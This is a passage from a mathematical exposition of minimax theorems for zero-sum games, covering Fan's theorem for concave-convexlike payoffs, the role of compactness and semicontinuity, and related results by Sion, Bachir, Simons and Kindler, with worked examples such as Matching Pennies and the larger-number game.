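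Holzman also gives a condition under which player 1 has an optimal strategy in a countable game. To make the condition easier to state, the game is enlarged with every strategy that wins against only some of the opposing strategies that an existing strategy beats. These additions don't help player 1. Whenever the enlarged game contains an infinite sequence of strategies, each at least as good as the one before against every opposing strategy, it must also contain a strategy at least as good as all of them. Even when this condition holds, the optimal probabilities can be irrational although every payoff is 0 or 1, which cannot happen in a finite game with a unique optimal strategy.

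Steve Hanneke has extended Holzman's characterisation to all bounded payoffs. Hanneke's condition excludes infinite tables of the same shape as the larger-number game in which every payoff on one side of the diagonal is smaller, by a fixed margin, than every payoff on the other. The Sion–Wolfe game contains such a table, formed by numbers that increase towards 1/2. The versions with α between 1/2 and 1, which have a value but are not totally minimax, also contain one.

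## Concavelike and convexlike payoffs: Fan's theorem

In Matching Pennies, a fair coin toss guarantees a player more than choosing heads or tails does. But randomising gains nothing if, for every mixture of strategies, the player has a single strategy that does at least as well against everything the opponent can play. Ky Fan proved in 1953 that a game where this holds for both players has a value in pure strategies if one player's strategy set is compact and the payoff is suitably semicontinuous on it.

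### The definitions

A payoff f is concavelike in x if, for any two strategies x₁ and x₂ of player 1 and any weight λ between 0 and 1, he has a strategy x₀ such that

f(x₀,y) ≥ λf(x₁,y) + (1 − λ)f(x₂,y) for every y in Y.

It is convexlike in y if, for any two strategies y₁ and y₂ of player 2 and any such λ, she has a strategy y₀ such that

f(x,y₀) ≤ λf(x,y₁) + (1 − λ)f(x,y₂) for every x in X.

A payoff with both properties is concave-convexlike. Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, wrote "concave" and "convex", and Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, used "concavelike" and "convexlike". Fan's x is the minimiser's choice, so his "convex on X" means convexlike in y here.

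The strategy x₀ may depend on x₁, x₂ and λ, but the same x₀ must satisfy the inequality for every y. If x₀ could depend on y, every payoff function would be concavelike, because the better of x₁ and x₂ against a given y gives a payoff at least as large as their weighted average.

The definition is stated for mixtures of two strategies, but it extends to all finite mixtures. Suppose player 1 wants to play x₁ with probability 1/2 and x₂ and x₃ with probability 1/4 each. Some strategy x′ does at least as well as a coin toss between x₂ and x₃, and some x₀ does at least as well as a coin toss between x₁ and x′. This x₀ does at least as well as the whole mixture. In *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002) interpret the definition to mean that for every mixed strategy using finitely many pure strategies, some pure strategy dominates it.

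### Strategies that cannot be averaged

Concavity is defined only when strategies can be averaged. Fan's definition compares payoffs, which are numbers, so it requires no structure on the strategy sets.

For example, suppose that player 2 buries one kilogram of gold dust along a strip of land one kilometre long. She spreads a fraction y of it evenly over the left half and the rest evenly over the right half. Player 1, who doesn't know y, digs up a plot with a total length of half a kilometre, possibly in several pieces. If a length a of his plot lies in the left half, he finds

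2ay + 2(1/2 − a)(1 − y)

kilograms of gold. His strategies are sets of points, and there is no obvious way to take three quarters of one plot and a quarter of another. The payoff is concavelike all the same. Given two plots with left-hand lengths a₁ and a₂, any plot with left-hand length λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂ pays exactly the weighted average against every y. If the two plots are the left half and the right half of the strip, the stretch from 1/4 to 3/4 does as well as a coin toss between them. It finds half a kilogram whatever y is, and player 2 can hold him to that amount by choosing y = 1/2, so the value is 1/2.

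Even when the strategies are numbers, x₀ need not be the weighted average of x₁ and x₂. The payoff (xy)³ on [−1,1] × [−1,1] meets von Neumann's condition (K) but is not concave in x. Tossing a fair coin between x = 0 and x = 1 gives an expected payoff of y³/2, while the midpoint x = 1/2 gives y³/8, which is less when y is positive. The cube root of 1/2, about 0.79, gives exactly y³/2. In general, x₀ is the number whose cube is the weighted average of the cubes of x₁ and x₂, so the payoff is concavelike in x, and by the same argument convexlike in y. Relabelling the strategies does not affect whether a payoff is concavelike, though it can destroy concavity.

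### Which payoffs qualify

If X is convex and f is concave in x, then f is concavelike in x, because we can take x₀ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. Likewise, if Y is convex and f is convex in y, then f is convexlike in y. The mixed extension of a finite game is bilinear, so the expected payoff from λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ is the weighted average of the expected payoffs from p₁ and p₂, and the expected payoff is concave-convexlike. Fan's theorem therefore includes von Neumann's theorem for finite games. Sion points out that neither the concave-convexlike condition nor the quasi-concave-convex condition implies the other.

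A payoff is also concavelike in x if player 1 has a dominant strategy, one that pays at least as much as any other against every y. He can use it as x₀ in every case. If X is finite, there is no other way to satisfy the definition:

1. Since X is finite, player 1 has a strategy a that no other strategy improves on, meaning that a strategy at least as good as a against every y must give the same payoffs as a. Let b be any other strategy.
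2. For every λ < 1, some strategy does at least as well as the mixture of a and b with weights λ and 1 − λ. As λ approaches 1, one of the finitely many strategies, say c, must serve again and again.
3. In the limit, c is at least as good as a against every y, so c gives the same payoffs as a. Hence a itself does at least as well as a mixture of a and b, and therefore at least as well as b.

Since b was arbitrary, a is dominant. A finite game is therefore concave-convexlike exactly when both players have dominant strategies, and the definition is mainly interesting for infinite games.

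Matching Pennies has no dominant strategies, so it must fail the test. Take x₁ = heads, x₂ = tails and λ = 1/2. These strategies give player 1 payoffs of 1 and −1 against heads, and −1 and 1 against tails, so the average is 0 in both cases. Then x₀ would have to give player 1 at least 0 in both cases, but heads gives −1 against tails and tails gives −1 against heads. The test fails for player 2 for the same reason. Her average loss from heads and tails is 0 whichever side player 1 chooses, but she loses 1 if she plays heads against heads or tails against tails.

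A game may have no value if its payoff is convexlike in y but not concavelike in x. For example, if player 2 may choose any y in [−1,1] while player 1 keeps his two strategies, the payoff xy is convexlike in y but still not concavelike in x. As shown earlier, the lower and upper values of this game differ by 1.

### The geometry

Take a finite list x₁, …, xₙ of player 1's strategies. Each strategy y of player 2 corresponds to the point (f(x₁,y), …, f(xₙ,y)) in n-dimensional space. Player 2 wants all the coordinates to be small. Now add every point that is worse for her, and let C be the set of all points z such that, for some y,

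zᵢ ≥ f(xᵢ,y) for i = 1, …, n.

If f is convexlike in y, then C is convex. Suppose that z and z′ are in C, so that each coordinate of z is at least the corresponding payoff under some strategy y₁, and each coordinate of z′ is at least the corresponding payoff under some y₂. Then, for any λ in [0, 1], each coordinate of λz + (1 − λ)z′ is at least the same weighted average of the two payoffs. Since f is convexlike in y, some y₀ gives a payoff no greater than this average against every x, so λz + (1 − λ)z′ is also in C.

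Without the added points, the set need not be convex. For instance, if player 2 has finitely many strategies, the set has only finitely many points. But if one of those strategies is dominant, C is a single quadrant with its corner at that strategy's point, and so is convex.

The payoff (x − y)² on the unit square is convexlike in y but not concavelike in x, and one curve illustrates both facts. Against x = 0 and x = 1, player 2's strategies give the payoff pairs (y², (1 − y)²). These form a curve from (0,1) through (1/4,1/4) to (1,0), and the region above it is convex. Against y = 0 and y = 1, player 1's strategies give the same curve, (x², (1 − x)²). Player 1 wants large payoffs, so for him we add the points below the curve. The resulting region contains (1,0) and (0,1) but not their midpoint (1/2,1/2), because x² ≥ 1/2 requires x ≥ 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and (1 − x)² ≥ 1/2 requires x ≤ 1 − 1/√2 ≈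 0.29. So no single x does as well against both y = 0 and y = 1 as a coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1.

If Y is compact and f is lower semicontinuous in y, the converse is true as well: f is convexlike in y if C is convex for every finite list. The proof uses a consequence of compactness that Fan's theorem also needs. In a compact set, if any finitely many members of a collection of closed sets have a common point, then the whole collection has one. (Otherwise the complements of the closed sets would be open sets that cover the compact set, and finitely many of them would already cover it.)

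Fix y₁, y₂ and λ. For each x, let K(x) be the set of all y with f(x,y) ≤ λf(x,y₁) + (1 − λ)f(x,y₂). Each K(x) is closed because f is lower semicontinuous in y. For any finite list of x's, the weighted average of the points of y₁ and y₂ is in C, so some y is in all the corresponding sets K(x). By compactness, some y₀ is in K(x) for every x, so f is convexlike in y.

### The theorem and its proof

Fan's theorem, in the notation used here, is as follows. Let X be any nonempty set and Y a nonempty compact topological space. Suppose that f is lower semicontinuous in y for every x, and concave-convexlike. Then

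sup_x inf_y f(x,y) = inf_y sup_x f(x,y),

and some y* attains the outer infimum on the right. X needs no topology. Both Fan and Bachir (2024), in *Some new minimax theorems for generalized convexity*, who weakens some of the premises, let x be the minimiser, so the compact set is called X in their papers. They also assume that the compact space is Hausdorff, which the proof below does not use.

Exchanging the players and replacing f by −f gives a version of the theorem in which X is compact, f is upper semicontinuous in x, and Y can be any nonempty set. Player 1 then has an optimal strategy.

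The proof combines steps from *On Noncooperative Games, Minimax Theorems and Equilibrium Problems* (Frenk and Kassay, 2006). Let L and U be the lower and upper values. L is not −∞, since for any x the lower semicontinuous function f(x,·) has a minimum on Y. If L = ∞, then U = ∞ because L ≤ U, so we may assume that L is finite. We need a y* such that f(x,y*) ≤ L for every x. Player 2 then pays at most L by playing y*, so U = L and y* attains the upper value.

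1. For each x, the set of all y with f(x,y) ≤ L is closed, by semicontinuity. We are looking for a point that all these sets have in common. Since Y is compact, it is enough to find a common point for any finite list x₁, …, xₙ.
2. The largest of the payoffs f(x₁,y), …, f(xₙ,y) is a lower semicontinuous function of y, so it has a minimum m on Y. If m ≤ L, then the y that attains the minimum is a common point for the list. It remains to show that m ≤ L.
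3. Let C be the set defined above for this list, and let N be the set of points whose coordinates are all less than m. If some z were in both, there would be a y with f(xᵢ,y) ≤ zᵢ < m for every i, which contradicts the definition of m. C is convex because f is convexlike in y, and N is clearly convex. Two disjoint convex sets in n-dimensional space always have a hyperplane between them. This means that there are numbers p₁, …, pₙ, not all zero, and a number c such that Σ pᵢzᵢ ≥ c for every z in C and Σ pᵢzᵢ ≤ c for every z in N.
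4. None of the pᵢ is negative. The coordinates of points in C can be as large as we like, so a negative pᵢ would bring the sum below c. Dividing c and all the pᵢ by the sum of the pᵢ turns the pᵢ into probabilities. Points of N come as close as we like to (m, …, m), where the sum is m, so m ≤ c. Therefore Σ pᵢf(xᵢ,y) ≥ m for every y.
5. So player 1 would guarantee at least m by mixing x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Since f is concavelike in x, he has a single strategy x₀ that does at least as well as this mixture against every y. Then x₀ guarantees at least m. No strategy guarantees more than L, so m ≤ L.

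The game with payoff 4xy − 2x − y + 3 on the unit square illustrates how steps 2 to 5 produce a strategy. For the list x = 0 and x = 1, the payoffs are 3 − y and 1 + 3y. Their maximum is smallest at y = 1/2, where both equal 2.5, so m = 2.5. The hyperplane is a line whose weights p and 1 − p make p(3 − y) + (1 − p)(1 + 3y) constant in y, so p = 3/4. Mixing 0 and 1 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 therefore earns 2.5 against every y. Because the payoff is affine in x, the pure strategy x₀ = 1/4 earns the same and is player 1's optimal strategy.

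In the proof, compactness and semicontinuity reduce the problem to finite lists, convexlikeness in y supplies the hyperplane, and concavelikeness in x turns the weights into a strategy. Sion observes that for concave-convexlike payoffs the topological conditions are used only to reduce the problem to the finite-dimensional case. The other steps work for any two sets, and he states their conclusion as a separate theorem. Under this theorem, a game with a concave-convexlike payoff has a value if, for every c < U, player 1 has a finite list of strategies containing, for each y, at least one that yields more than c against y. The larger-number game has a concave-convexlike payoff even in pure strategies, because the larger of two numbers is at least as good as any mixture of them. It has no value, and it violates the condition on lists because player 2 can beat any finite list by naming a still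 larger number.

### From a value to a pure equilibrium

Fan's theorem guarantees an optimal strategy for player 2 but not for player 1. For example, suppose player 1 chooses a number below 1 and receives it, while player 2 chooses a y in [0,1] that does not affect the payoff. This game satisfies every premise of the theorem, yet player 1 has no optimal strategy.

If, in addition, X is compact and f is upper semicontinuous in x for every y, then there is a pure equilibrium. As in the two-move games, player 1's guarantee has a maximum on X, at some x*, and (x*, y*) is a saddle point because L = U. The payoff need only be semicontinuous in each variable separately, not jointly continuous.

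For this setting, in which both sets are compact and f is semicontinuous in each variable, Fan also found an exact condition. The game has a saddle point if and only if, for any finite lists x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₘ, there are x₀ in X and y₀ in Y such that

f(xᵢ,y₀) ≤ f(x₀,yₖ) for all i and k.

A saddle point (x*, y*) with value v meets this condition for all lists at once, because f(xᵢ,y*) ≤ v ≤ f(x*,yₖ). For the converse, suppose that L < c < U for some c. Since c < U, no y holds the payoff to c or less against every x. By compactness, there is then a finite list x₁, …, xₙ such that, for every y, at least one xᵢ pays more than c. Since L < c, there is in the same way a finite list y₁, …, yₘ such that, for every x, at least one yₖ holds the payoff below c. But for these lists the condition gives

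c < max_i f(xᵢ,y₀) ≤ min_k f(x₀,yₖ) < c,

which is impossible. So L = U, and both players attain the value.

Matching Pennies fails the condition when both lists contain both sides of the coin. For any y₀, player 1 can choose a side that gives him a payoff of 1, and for any x₀, player 2 can choose a side that gives player 1 −1, so the condition would require 1 ≤ −1.

Concave-convexlike payoffs always satisfy the condition. By von Neumann's theorem, the finite game with payoffs f(xᵢ,yₖ) has a value v in mixed strategies. Player 1's optimal mixture of the xᵢ gives an expected payoff of at least v against each yₖ, and by concavelikeness some pure strategy x₀ does at least as well. Player 2's optimal mixture of the yₖ keeps the expected payoff to at most v against each xᵢ, and by convexlikeness some pure strategy y₀ does too. Hence f(xᵢ,y₀) ≤ v ≤ f(x₀,yₖ) for all i and k.

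### Kneser, Fan and a shorter proof

In 1952 Hellmuth Kneser published a two-page note proving a minimax theorem for payoffs that are affine in each variable. His strategy sets are convex subsets of vector spaces. Only one of them has to be compact, with the payoff semicontinuous on it, and the other needs no topology. Fan kept these topological conditions but dropped the requirement that the strategy sets lie in vector spaces. He presented the result in a report dated December 1952 and published it the following year. Simons credits Fan as the first to extend minimax theorems beyond convex subsets of vector spaces. Frenk and colleagues note that in 1957 J. E. L. Peck and A. L. Dulmage, unaware of Fan's theorem, extended Kneser's only to payoffs that are concave in one variable and convex in the other.

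Fan's own proof adapts Kneser's and does not use a separation theorem. Instead it combines player 1's strategies two at a time. Suppose that, against every y, at least one of x₁ and x₂ pays player 1 a positive amount. Then he has a single strategy that pays a positive amount against every y:

- If x₁ or x₂ has this property, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, wherever x₁ pays zero or less, x₂ pays a positive amount. Let μ₁ be the largest value of −f(x₁,y)/f(x₂,y) over all such y. It is the amount of x₂ that player 1 needs, per unit of x₁, to cover the losses of x₁. Let μ₂ be the amount of x₁ that he needs, per unit of x₂, to cover the losses of x₂.
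- If μ₁μ₂ < 1, he can mix x₁ and x₂ in the proportion 1 to r, where r is slightly larger than μ₁. This mixture covers both kinds of losses and pays a positive amount on average against every y. Since f is concavelike in x, some single strategy does at least as well.
- If μ₁μ₂ ≥ 1, take a y₁ that attains μ₁ and a y₂ that attains μ₂. Player 2 could mix them so that x₁ earns exactly 0 on average, and x₂ would then earn 0 or less. Since f is convexlike in y, some single y₀ would hold both x₁ and x₂ to 0 or less, contrary to the assumption.

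For a longer list, Fan uses induction, restricting player 2 to the strategies against which the last strategy in the list, xₙ, has a payoff of zero or less. The restricted game still satisfies the premises, so by induction a single strategy x′ has a positive payoff against all of them. Fan then combines x′ with xₙ using the argument for two strategies. Subtracting a constant from the payoff extends the result to thresholds other than 0, and compactness extends it from finite lists to all of X.

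Borwein and Zhuang (1986), in *On Fan's minimax theorem*, shortened the proof to three pages by separating convex sets, as above. Borwein (2014), in *A very complicated proof of the minimax theorem*, lists compactness plus separation among the ways to prove von Neumann's theorem and adds that this method also covers the concave-convexlike case. He attaches Sion's name to that case, although Sion credited it to Kneser and Fan.

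Frenk and colleagues consider Kneser's argument the most elementary of those they survey. They also show that the theorems of von Neumann (for finite tables), Fan and Kneser follow from one another by short arguments about compact sets. Von Neumann's theorem implies Fan's, which implies Kneser's. Kneser's theorem implies that a hyperplane separates two disjoint closed convex sets in finite-dimensional space if one of them is compact, and this separation result implies von Neumann's theorem. Von Neumann, who later handled Fan's paper as editor, had therefore already proved the substance of Fan's result in 1928.

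## What compactness and semicontinuity contribute

A zero-sum game with a concave-convexlike payoff may have no value, even if the payoff is linear in each variable. People sometimes incorrectly shorten Fan's theorem to the claim that every such game has one.

### Two games without a value

Suppose each player chooses a real number and player 2 pays player 1 the sum, f(x,y) = x + y. The payoff is continuous and affine in each variable, so it is concave-convexlike. But player 2 can make the payoff arbitrarily low against any x, and player 1 can make it arbitrarily high against any y, so L = −∞ and U = ∞.

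A game can lack a value even when its payoffs are bounded. In the larger-number game, the player who names the larger integer wins. The payoff in its mixed extension is a probability and is bilinear, but the lower value L is 0 and the upper value U is 1.

Fan's theorem requires a topology on Y that makes Y compact and f lower semicontinuous in y at the same time. Either property alone costs nothing. If every subset of Y counts as open, every function on Y is continuous. If only Y and the empty set count as open, Y is compact. So the theorem needs a single topology that does both, and neither game has one:

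- With such a topology, x + y would have a minimum over y for each x, which it does not.
- In the larger-number game, consider player 2's mixed strategies that hold player 1's chance of winning to at most 1/2 when he names s. They would form a closed set for each s. These sets shrink as s grows, and any finitely many of them have a common member. Compactness would give them all a common member, but against any mixed strategy of hers player 1 wins almost surely by naming a large enough s.

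### Finite lists

The theorem of Sion that replaces topology with a condition on finite lists shows exactly what is missing. Consider a game between the two orders of play. Player 1 announces a finite list of strategies, player 2 sees the list and chooses y, and player 1 then picks from his list, knowing y. The most he can secure in this way is

M = sup inf_y max_i f(xᵢ,y),

where the supremum is over all finite lists x₁, …, xₙ. A list may have a single entry, so L ≤ M. Choosing from a list is never better than choosing from all of X, so M ≤ U.

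The condition in Sion's theorem is that for every c < U, some finite list of strategies includes, for each y, one whose payoff against y is greater than c. This is equivalent to M = U.

For every concave-convexlike payoff, L = M. The separation argument from the proof of Fan's theorem needs no topology, and for any finite list of player 1's strategies it gives a single strategy that guarantees at least as much as the list does. So a concave-convexlike game has a value if M = U.

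The condition is also necessary, whatever the payoff function. If L = U and c < U, then some x guarantees more than c, so the list containing only x suffices. A concave-convexlike game therefore has a value exactly when M = U.

Compactness and semicontinuity are one way to obtain M = U, since they reduce the whole of X to finite lists. Fan's theorem thus has two separate parts, with the shape of the payoff giving L = M and the topology giving M = U. In a game without a value, either equality can fail.

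| Game | L | M | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x − y)² on the unit square | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x + y on the real line | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |
| Larger-number game, mixed strategies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Matching Pennies player 1 can list both sides of the coin, and in the game with payoff (x − y)² he can list 0 and 1. Each list guarantees him U, but no single strategy does.

Finite lists don't help in the other two games. If player 1 lists finitely many real numbers x, player 2 can pick a y negative enough to push every sum x + y below any given level. If he lists finitely many mixed strategies for the larger-number game, she can name a number large enough to beat each of them with probability close to 1.

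One can sometimes check the condition directly. Suppose that for every ε > 0 player 1 has a finite list of strategies such that, for each of his strategies, some strategy on the list gives a payoff within ε of it against every y. Then U ≤ M + ε for every ε, so M = U. This argument applies to the payoff 4xy − 2x − y + 3 on the open square 0 < x < 1, 0 < y < 1. Neither strategy set is compact, but a fine enough finite grid of numbers between 0 and 1 is a suitable list, and the value is still 2.5.

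Sion also gives the symmetric condition for player 2: for every c > L, she has a finite set of strategies such that, against each x, at least one of them keeps the payoff below c. This condition, too, is necessary and sufficient for a concave-convexlike game to have a value.

### Small changes to the game

Pinelis (1991), in *Criterion for complete determinacy for concave-convexlike games*, found another necessary and sufficient condition, that a certain functional (a function of functions) be upper semicontinuous at zero. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, cite the criterion in a proof about the error rates of learning algorithms, where learning can be treated as a game against an unknown distribution of data. They then prove their result directly by giving the optimal algorithm.

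One can build a criterion of this kind from Sion's lists when the payoff is bounded. Let z be a function that adds a surcharge z(y) to player 2's payment when she chooses y, and let

w(z) = sup_x inf_y [f(x,y) + z(y)]

be the lower value of the game with surcharges. Then w(0) = L. Call z close to zero if z(y) is small for each y in some finite list. Elsewhere it may be anything. Upper semicontinuity at zero means that w cannot jump up: for every c > L there are a finite list and an ε > 0 such that w(z) < c whenever all surcharges on the list are smaller than ε.

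If the surcharge is zero on the list and enormous everywhere else, player 2 has to choose from the list. If w does not jump up at zero, then for every c > L she has a finite list that keeps player 1's payoff below c. Conversely, if she has such a list for every c > L, small surcharges on it raise her payment only slightly. Upper semicontinuity of w at zero is therefore equivalent to the mirror image of Sion's condition, and a bounded concave-convexlike game has a value exactly when w is upper semicontinuous at zero.

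The larger-number game with pure strategies fails this test. Its payoff is concave-convexlike and L = 0. Suppose the surcharge z is 2 on every number above N and 0 on the others. If player 1 names N, player 2 either loses or incurs the surcharge, so w(z) = 1. This holds however large N is, so w jumps from 0 to 1.

### Convexity in finite dimensions

If the payoff is concave in x and convex in y in the ordinary sense, convexity can replace many of the topological assumptions. Perchet and Vigeral (2015), in *A Minmax Theorem for Concave-convex Mappings with no Regularity Assumptions*, proved that such a game on two convex sets has a value if the payoff is bounded and one of the sets is bounded and finite-dimensional. They assume no semicontinuity, and the bounded set need not be closed.

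This follows from Fan's theorem. Suppose that Y is the bounded set and that |f| ≤ B. Let y₀ be a point in the relative interior of Y. For 0 < δ < 1, let Y_δ be the closure of the set obtained by shrinking Y towards y₀ by the factor 1 − δ. Then Y_δ is convex and compact and lies in the relative interior of Y.

1. A convex function on a finite-dimensional set is continuous in the interior and can jump only at the edge. So f is continuous in y on Y_δ, and by Fan's theorem the game on X and Y_δ has a value v. Since player 2 has fewer strategies than before, v ≥ U.
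2. For any c < v, player 1 has a strategy x that earns at least c against everything in Y_δ. Take any y in Y. The point (1 − δ)y + δy₀ is in Y_δ, so by convexity c ≤ (1 − δ)f(x,y) + δf(x,y₀) ≤ (1 − δ)f(x,y) + δB.
3. Hence x guarantees at least (c − δB)/(1 − δ) in the whole game. Since c can be as close to v as we like, and v ≥ U, we get L ≥ (U − δB)/(1 − δ). As δ shrinks to 0, the right-hand side approaches U, so L ≥ U.

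Perchet and Vigeral support their claim that the assumptions are minimal with several examples. It is easy to find games that fail when one assumption is missing:

- *Neither set bounded.* Let f(x,y) = x/(x + y), where both players choose numbers of at least 1. This is the share of a prize that player 1 wins if the shares are proportional to effort and effort is free. The payoff is continuous, lies between 0 and 1, and is concave in x and convex in y. Each player can make the other's share negligible, so L = 0 and U = 1.
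- *Unbounded payoff.* Let f(x,y) = xy with x ≥ 0 and 0 < y ≤ 1. For any x, player 2 can bring the payoff close to 0, so L = 0. For any y, player 1 can make it as large as he likes, so U = ∞. If she may also choose y = 0, her set becomes compact and the value is 0, so one added strategy closes an infinite gap.
- *Infinitely many dimensions.* In the mixed extension of the larger-number game, the payoff and both strategy sets are bounded, but the players choose infinitely long lists of probabilities.

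The theorem does not extend to convexlike payoffs. Suppose that player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both in [0,1), and that player 1 wins 1 if x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. The payoff is concave-convexlike, as in the larger-number game, and both strategy sets are bounded intervals, but L = 0 and U = 1. Relabelling the strategies in the larger-number game can make its strategy sets bounded, but it preserves the convexlike condition and does not give the game a value. The ordinary convexity that Perchet and Vigeral assume, by contrast, depends on the labels.

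### Sequences of strategies

Bachir replaces compactness and semicontinuity with an inequality modelled on one by Simons. In the notation used here, it requires that

U ≤ sup_x limsup f(x,y_α)

for every net (y_α) of player 2's strategies. A net is a generalised sequence, whose indices need only have the property that any two of them have a common later one. The limsup is the highest level to which the payoff keeps returning, or comes ever closer, as the net goes on. The inequality means that player 2 cannot do better in the long run by drifting through her strategies than she can by settling on one.

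In the larger-number game she can. Let yₙ = n. Every number that player 1 names loses to yₙ once n is large enough, and every mixture loses with probability tending to 1 as n grows. The right-hand side is therefore 0, while U = 1.

Every game with a value satisfies the inequality, because f(x,y_α) is never below inf_y f(x,y), so the right-hand side is at least L, which equals U when the game has a value. Bachir proved the converse under three conditions: f is bounded in y for each x; f is convexlike in y for some weight λ strictly between 0 and 1; and player 1 cannot guarantee more than L by mixing finitely many strategies. The last condition is weaker than concavelikeness because it concerns only the best guarantee, not every mixture.

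Bachir's proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends the separation of convex sets to infinite dimensions. When the payoff is fully concave-convexlike, a shorter proof uses finite lists of player 1's strategies. We may assume that L is finite. Since L = M, for every finite list and every ε > 0, player 2 has a strategy y that keeps the payoff at or below L + ε against every strategy on the list. Choose such a y for each pair of a list and an ε, and order the pairs so that a later pair has a list containing the earlier one and an ε no larger. The chosen strategies then form a net. Any given x is eventually on all the lists, so the limsup of its payoff along the net is at most L. The inequality then gives U ≤ L.

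If Y is compact, the net from this construction has a subnet that converges to some strategy y* in Y. By lower semicontinuity, f(x,y*) ≤ L for every x, so y* is optimal for player 2. Without compactness, the net may have no subnet that converges in Y. In the larger-number game, for example, it goes to infinity.

To show that the inequality can hold without compactness, Bachir gives a family of games on arbitrary sets. Each strategy y of player 2 has a number ξ(y), where ξ is bounded below, and the payoff is

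f(x,y) = inf_z [g(x,z) + K max(ξ(y) − ξ(z), 0)].

Here g is a payoff that is bounded in z for each x, and K ≥ 0 is a constant. Bachir also assumes that g satisfies a version of concavelikeness in x. Replacing y by y′ raises the payoff by at most K max(ξ(y′) − ξ(y), 0), so a strategy with a smaller ξ is at least as good for player 2 against every x. If ξ(y) is within ε of its infimum, then y is within Kε of the best she can do against each x. Hence U ≤ L + Kε for every ε > 0, and the game has a value even if g is not concavelike. The family shows that games on arbitrary sets can satisfy the inequality, but not that the inequality is easy to verify when no strategy is nearly dominant.

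Another of Bachir's results requires that the payoff be bounded and that player 1 have a best reply to every y. Player 2's set must also be closed under infinite mixtures, and f must be convex in y and scale in proportion to y, as an expected payoff does. With two further conditions, one on mixtures of player 1's strategies and one on the size of the family of payoff functions, the game has a value. The larger-number game shows why both the best replies and the infinite mixtures matter. If player 2 gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers, player 1 has no best reply, because some larger number always wins more often. Restricting her to finitely many numbers gives him a best reply, but her set is then no longer closed under infinite mixtures.

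### Games against every opponent

None of these theorems shows that compactness is necessary for a particular game to have a value. Simons proved in 1971 that it is necessary if a strategy set must give a value against a wide enough range of opposing sets.

In these games player 1 chooses a point x from a set X, player 2 chooses a linear function y from a set Y, and the payoff is y(x). Let X be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex subset of a Banach space, which is a vector space with a notion of length and no missing limits. By Simons's theorem, if the game has a value for every nonempty, bounded and convex set Y of continuous linear functions, then X is weakly compact, meaning compact in the coarsest topology that keeps all continuous linear functions continuous. The theorem also covers a more general class of vector spaces.

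Fan's theorem gives the converse. Each payoff y(x) is affine in both variables and weakly continuous in x, so if X is weakly compact, the game has a value for every convex Y. For a closed, bounded and convex X, the game therefore has a value for every convex Y exactly when X is weakly compact. In finite-dimensional spaces every closed and bounded set is compact, so this condition always holds.

In the larger-number game, player 1's mixed strategies are the lists of nonnegative numbers p₁, p₂, … with sum 1. They form a closed, bounded and convex set in the infinite-dimensional space of summable sequences. Each mixed strategy of player 2 gives a linear function on this space, namely player 1's chance of winning against it, and these functions form a bounded convex set. The game has no value, so by Fan's theorem player 1's set cannot be weakly compact. To see this directly, consider the sequence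 of strategies in which player 1 names 1 with certainty, then 2, then 3, and so on. Each number's probability is eventually 0 along this sequence, so a limit would have to be a list of zeros with sum 1, which is impossible.

Simons also showed that if every continuous linear function attains its supremum on X, so that player 1 has a best reply to each y, then the game has a value for every such Y. Together the two results prove a theorem of R. C. James: if every continuous linear function attains its supremum on a closed, bounded and convex set in a Banach space, the set is weakly compact. The condition fails on the lists of probabilities, where the function p₁/2 + 2p₂/3 + 3p₃/4 + … has supremum 1 but does not attain it.

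A related condition tells us when randomising over arbitrary sets works. Mixed extensions always have a bilinear payoff, so only the topological part of Fan's theorem is in question. Let f be bounded, and consider all sequences x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … for which the limits below exist. In 1976 Jürgen Kindler proved that the game has a value in mixed strategies with finitely many pure strategies each if always

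lim_n lim_m f(x_m,y_n) ≤ lim_m lim_n f(x_m,y_n).

On the left side, player 1 is far ahead in his sequence, and on the right side, player 2 is far ahead in hers. In the larger-number game, with x_m = m and y_n = n, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Simons's survey also contains a later theorem by Kindler that the condition holds if and only if the game and all its subgames have a value in such mixed strategies.

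For win-lose games this gives Holzman's characterisation for mixed strategies on countably many pure strategies. If the inequality fails, its left side is 1 and its right side is 0. One can then pick strategies alternately from the two sequences, each far enough along to beat all the opposing strategies picked so far, and the result is a copy of the larger-number game. It doesn't matter whether mixed strategies use finitely or countably many pure strategies, because cutting off the unlikely tail of a mixed strategy changes the expected payoffs by an arbitrarily small amount.

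## Quasi-concave and quasi-convex payoffs: Sion's theorem

Fan's condition compares a single strategy with a mixture, so it depends on averages of payoffs. Von Neumann's condition (K) averages only strategies and depends only on the order of the payoffs. By Sion's theorem, a game that satisfies (K) has a value if one strategy set is compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in each variable. The proof can't use a separating hyperplane as Fan's does, because one may not exist.

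### Level sets

Let X be convex. A payoff f is quasi-concave in x if, for every y and every level c, the set of x with f(x,y) ≥ c is convex. Equivalently, the payoff at any weighted average of x₁ and x₂ is at least the smaller of f(x₁,y) and f(x₂,y). Concavity is stronger, since it requires the payoff there to be at least the same weighted average of f(x₁,y) and f(x₂,y). Similarly, f is quasi-convex in y if, for every x and c, the set of y with f(x,y) ≤ c is convex. A payoff with both properties is quasi-concave-convex.

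The function 1/(1 + x²) on the real line is quasi-concave but not concave. It rises until x = 0 and then falls, so for every c the points where it is at least c form an interval. It is not concave because its value at x = 1.5 is about 0.31, which is less than 0.55, the average of its values 1 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 3. In one variable, the quasi-concave functions are those that never fall and then rise again. The function x² on [−1,1] is not quasi-concave because it falls and then rises, and the points where x² ≥ 1/4 form two separate intervals.

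An increasing function of a quasi-concave payoff is also quasi-concave, because it changes the values on the level sets but not the sets themselves. An increasing function of a concave payoff need not be concave. Sums preserve concavity but not quasi-concavity. For example, x³ and −x are both quasi-concave on [−1,1], but x³ − x is not, since it is nonnegative on [−1,0] and at 1 but negative between 0 and 1. The proof of Fan's theorem breaks down for quasi-concave payoffs because its hyperplane produces a weighted sum of payoffs, which need not be quasi-concave.

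### From von Neumann to Nikaido

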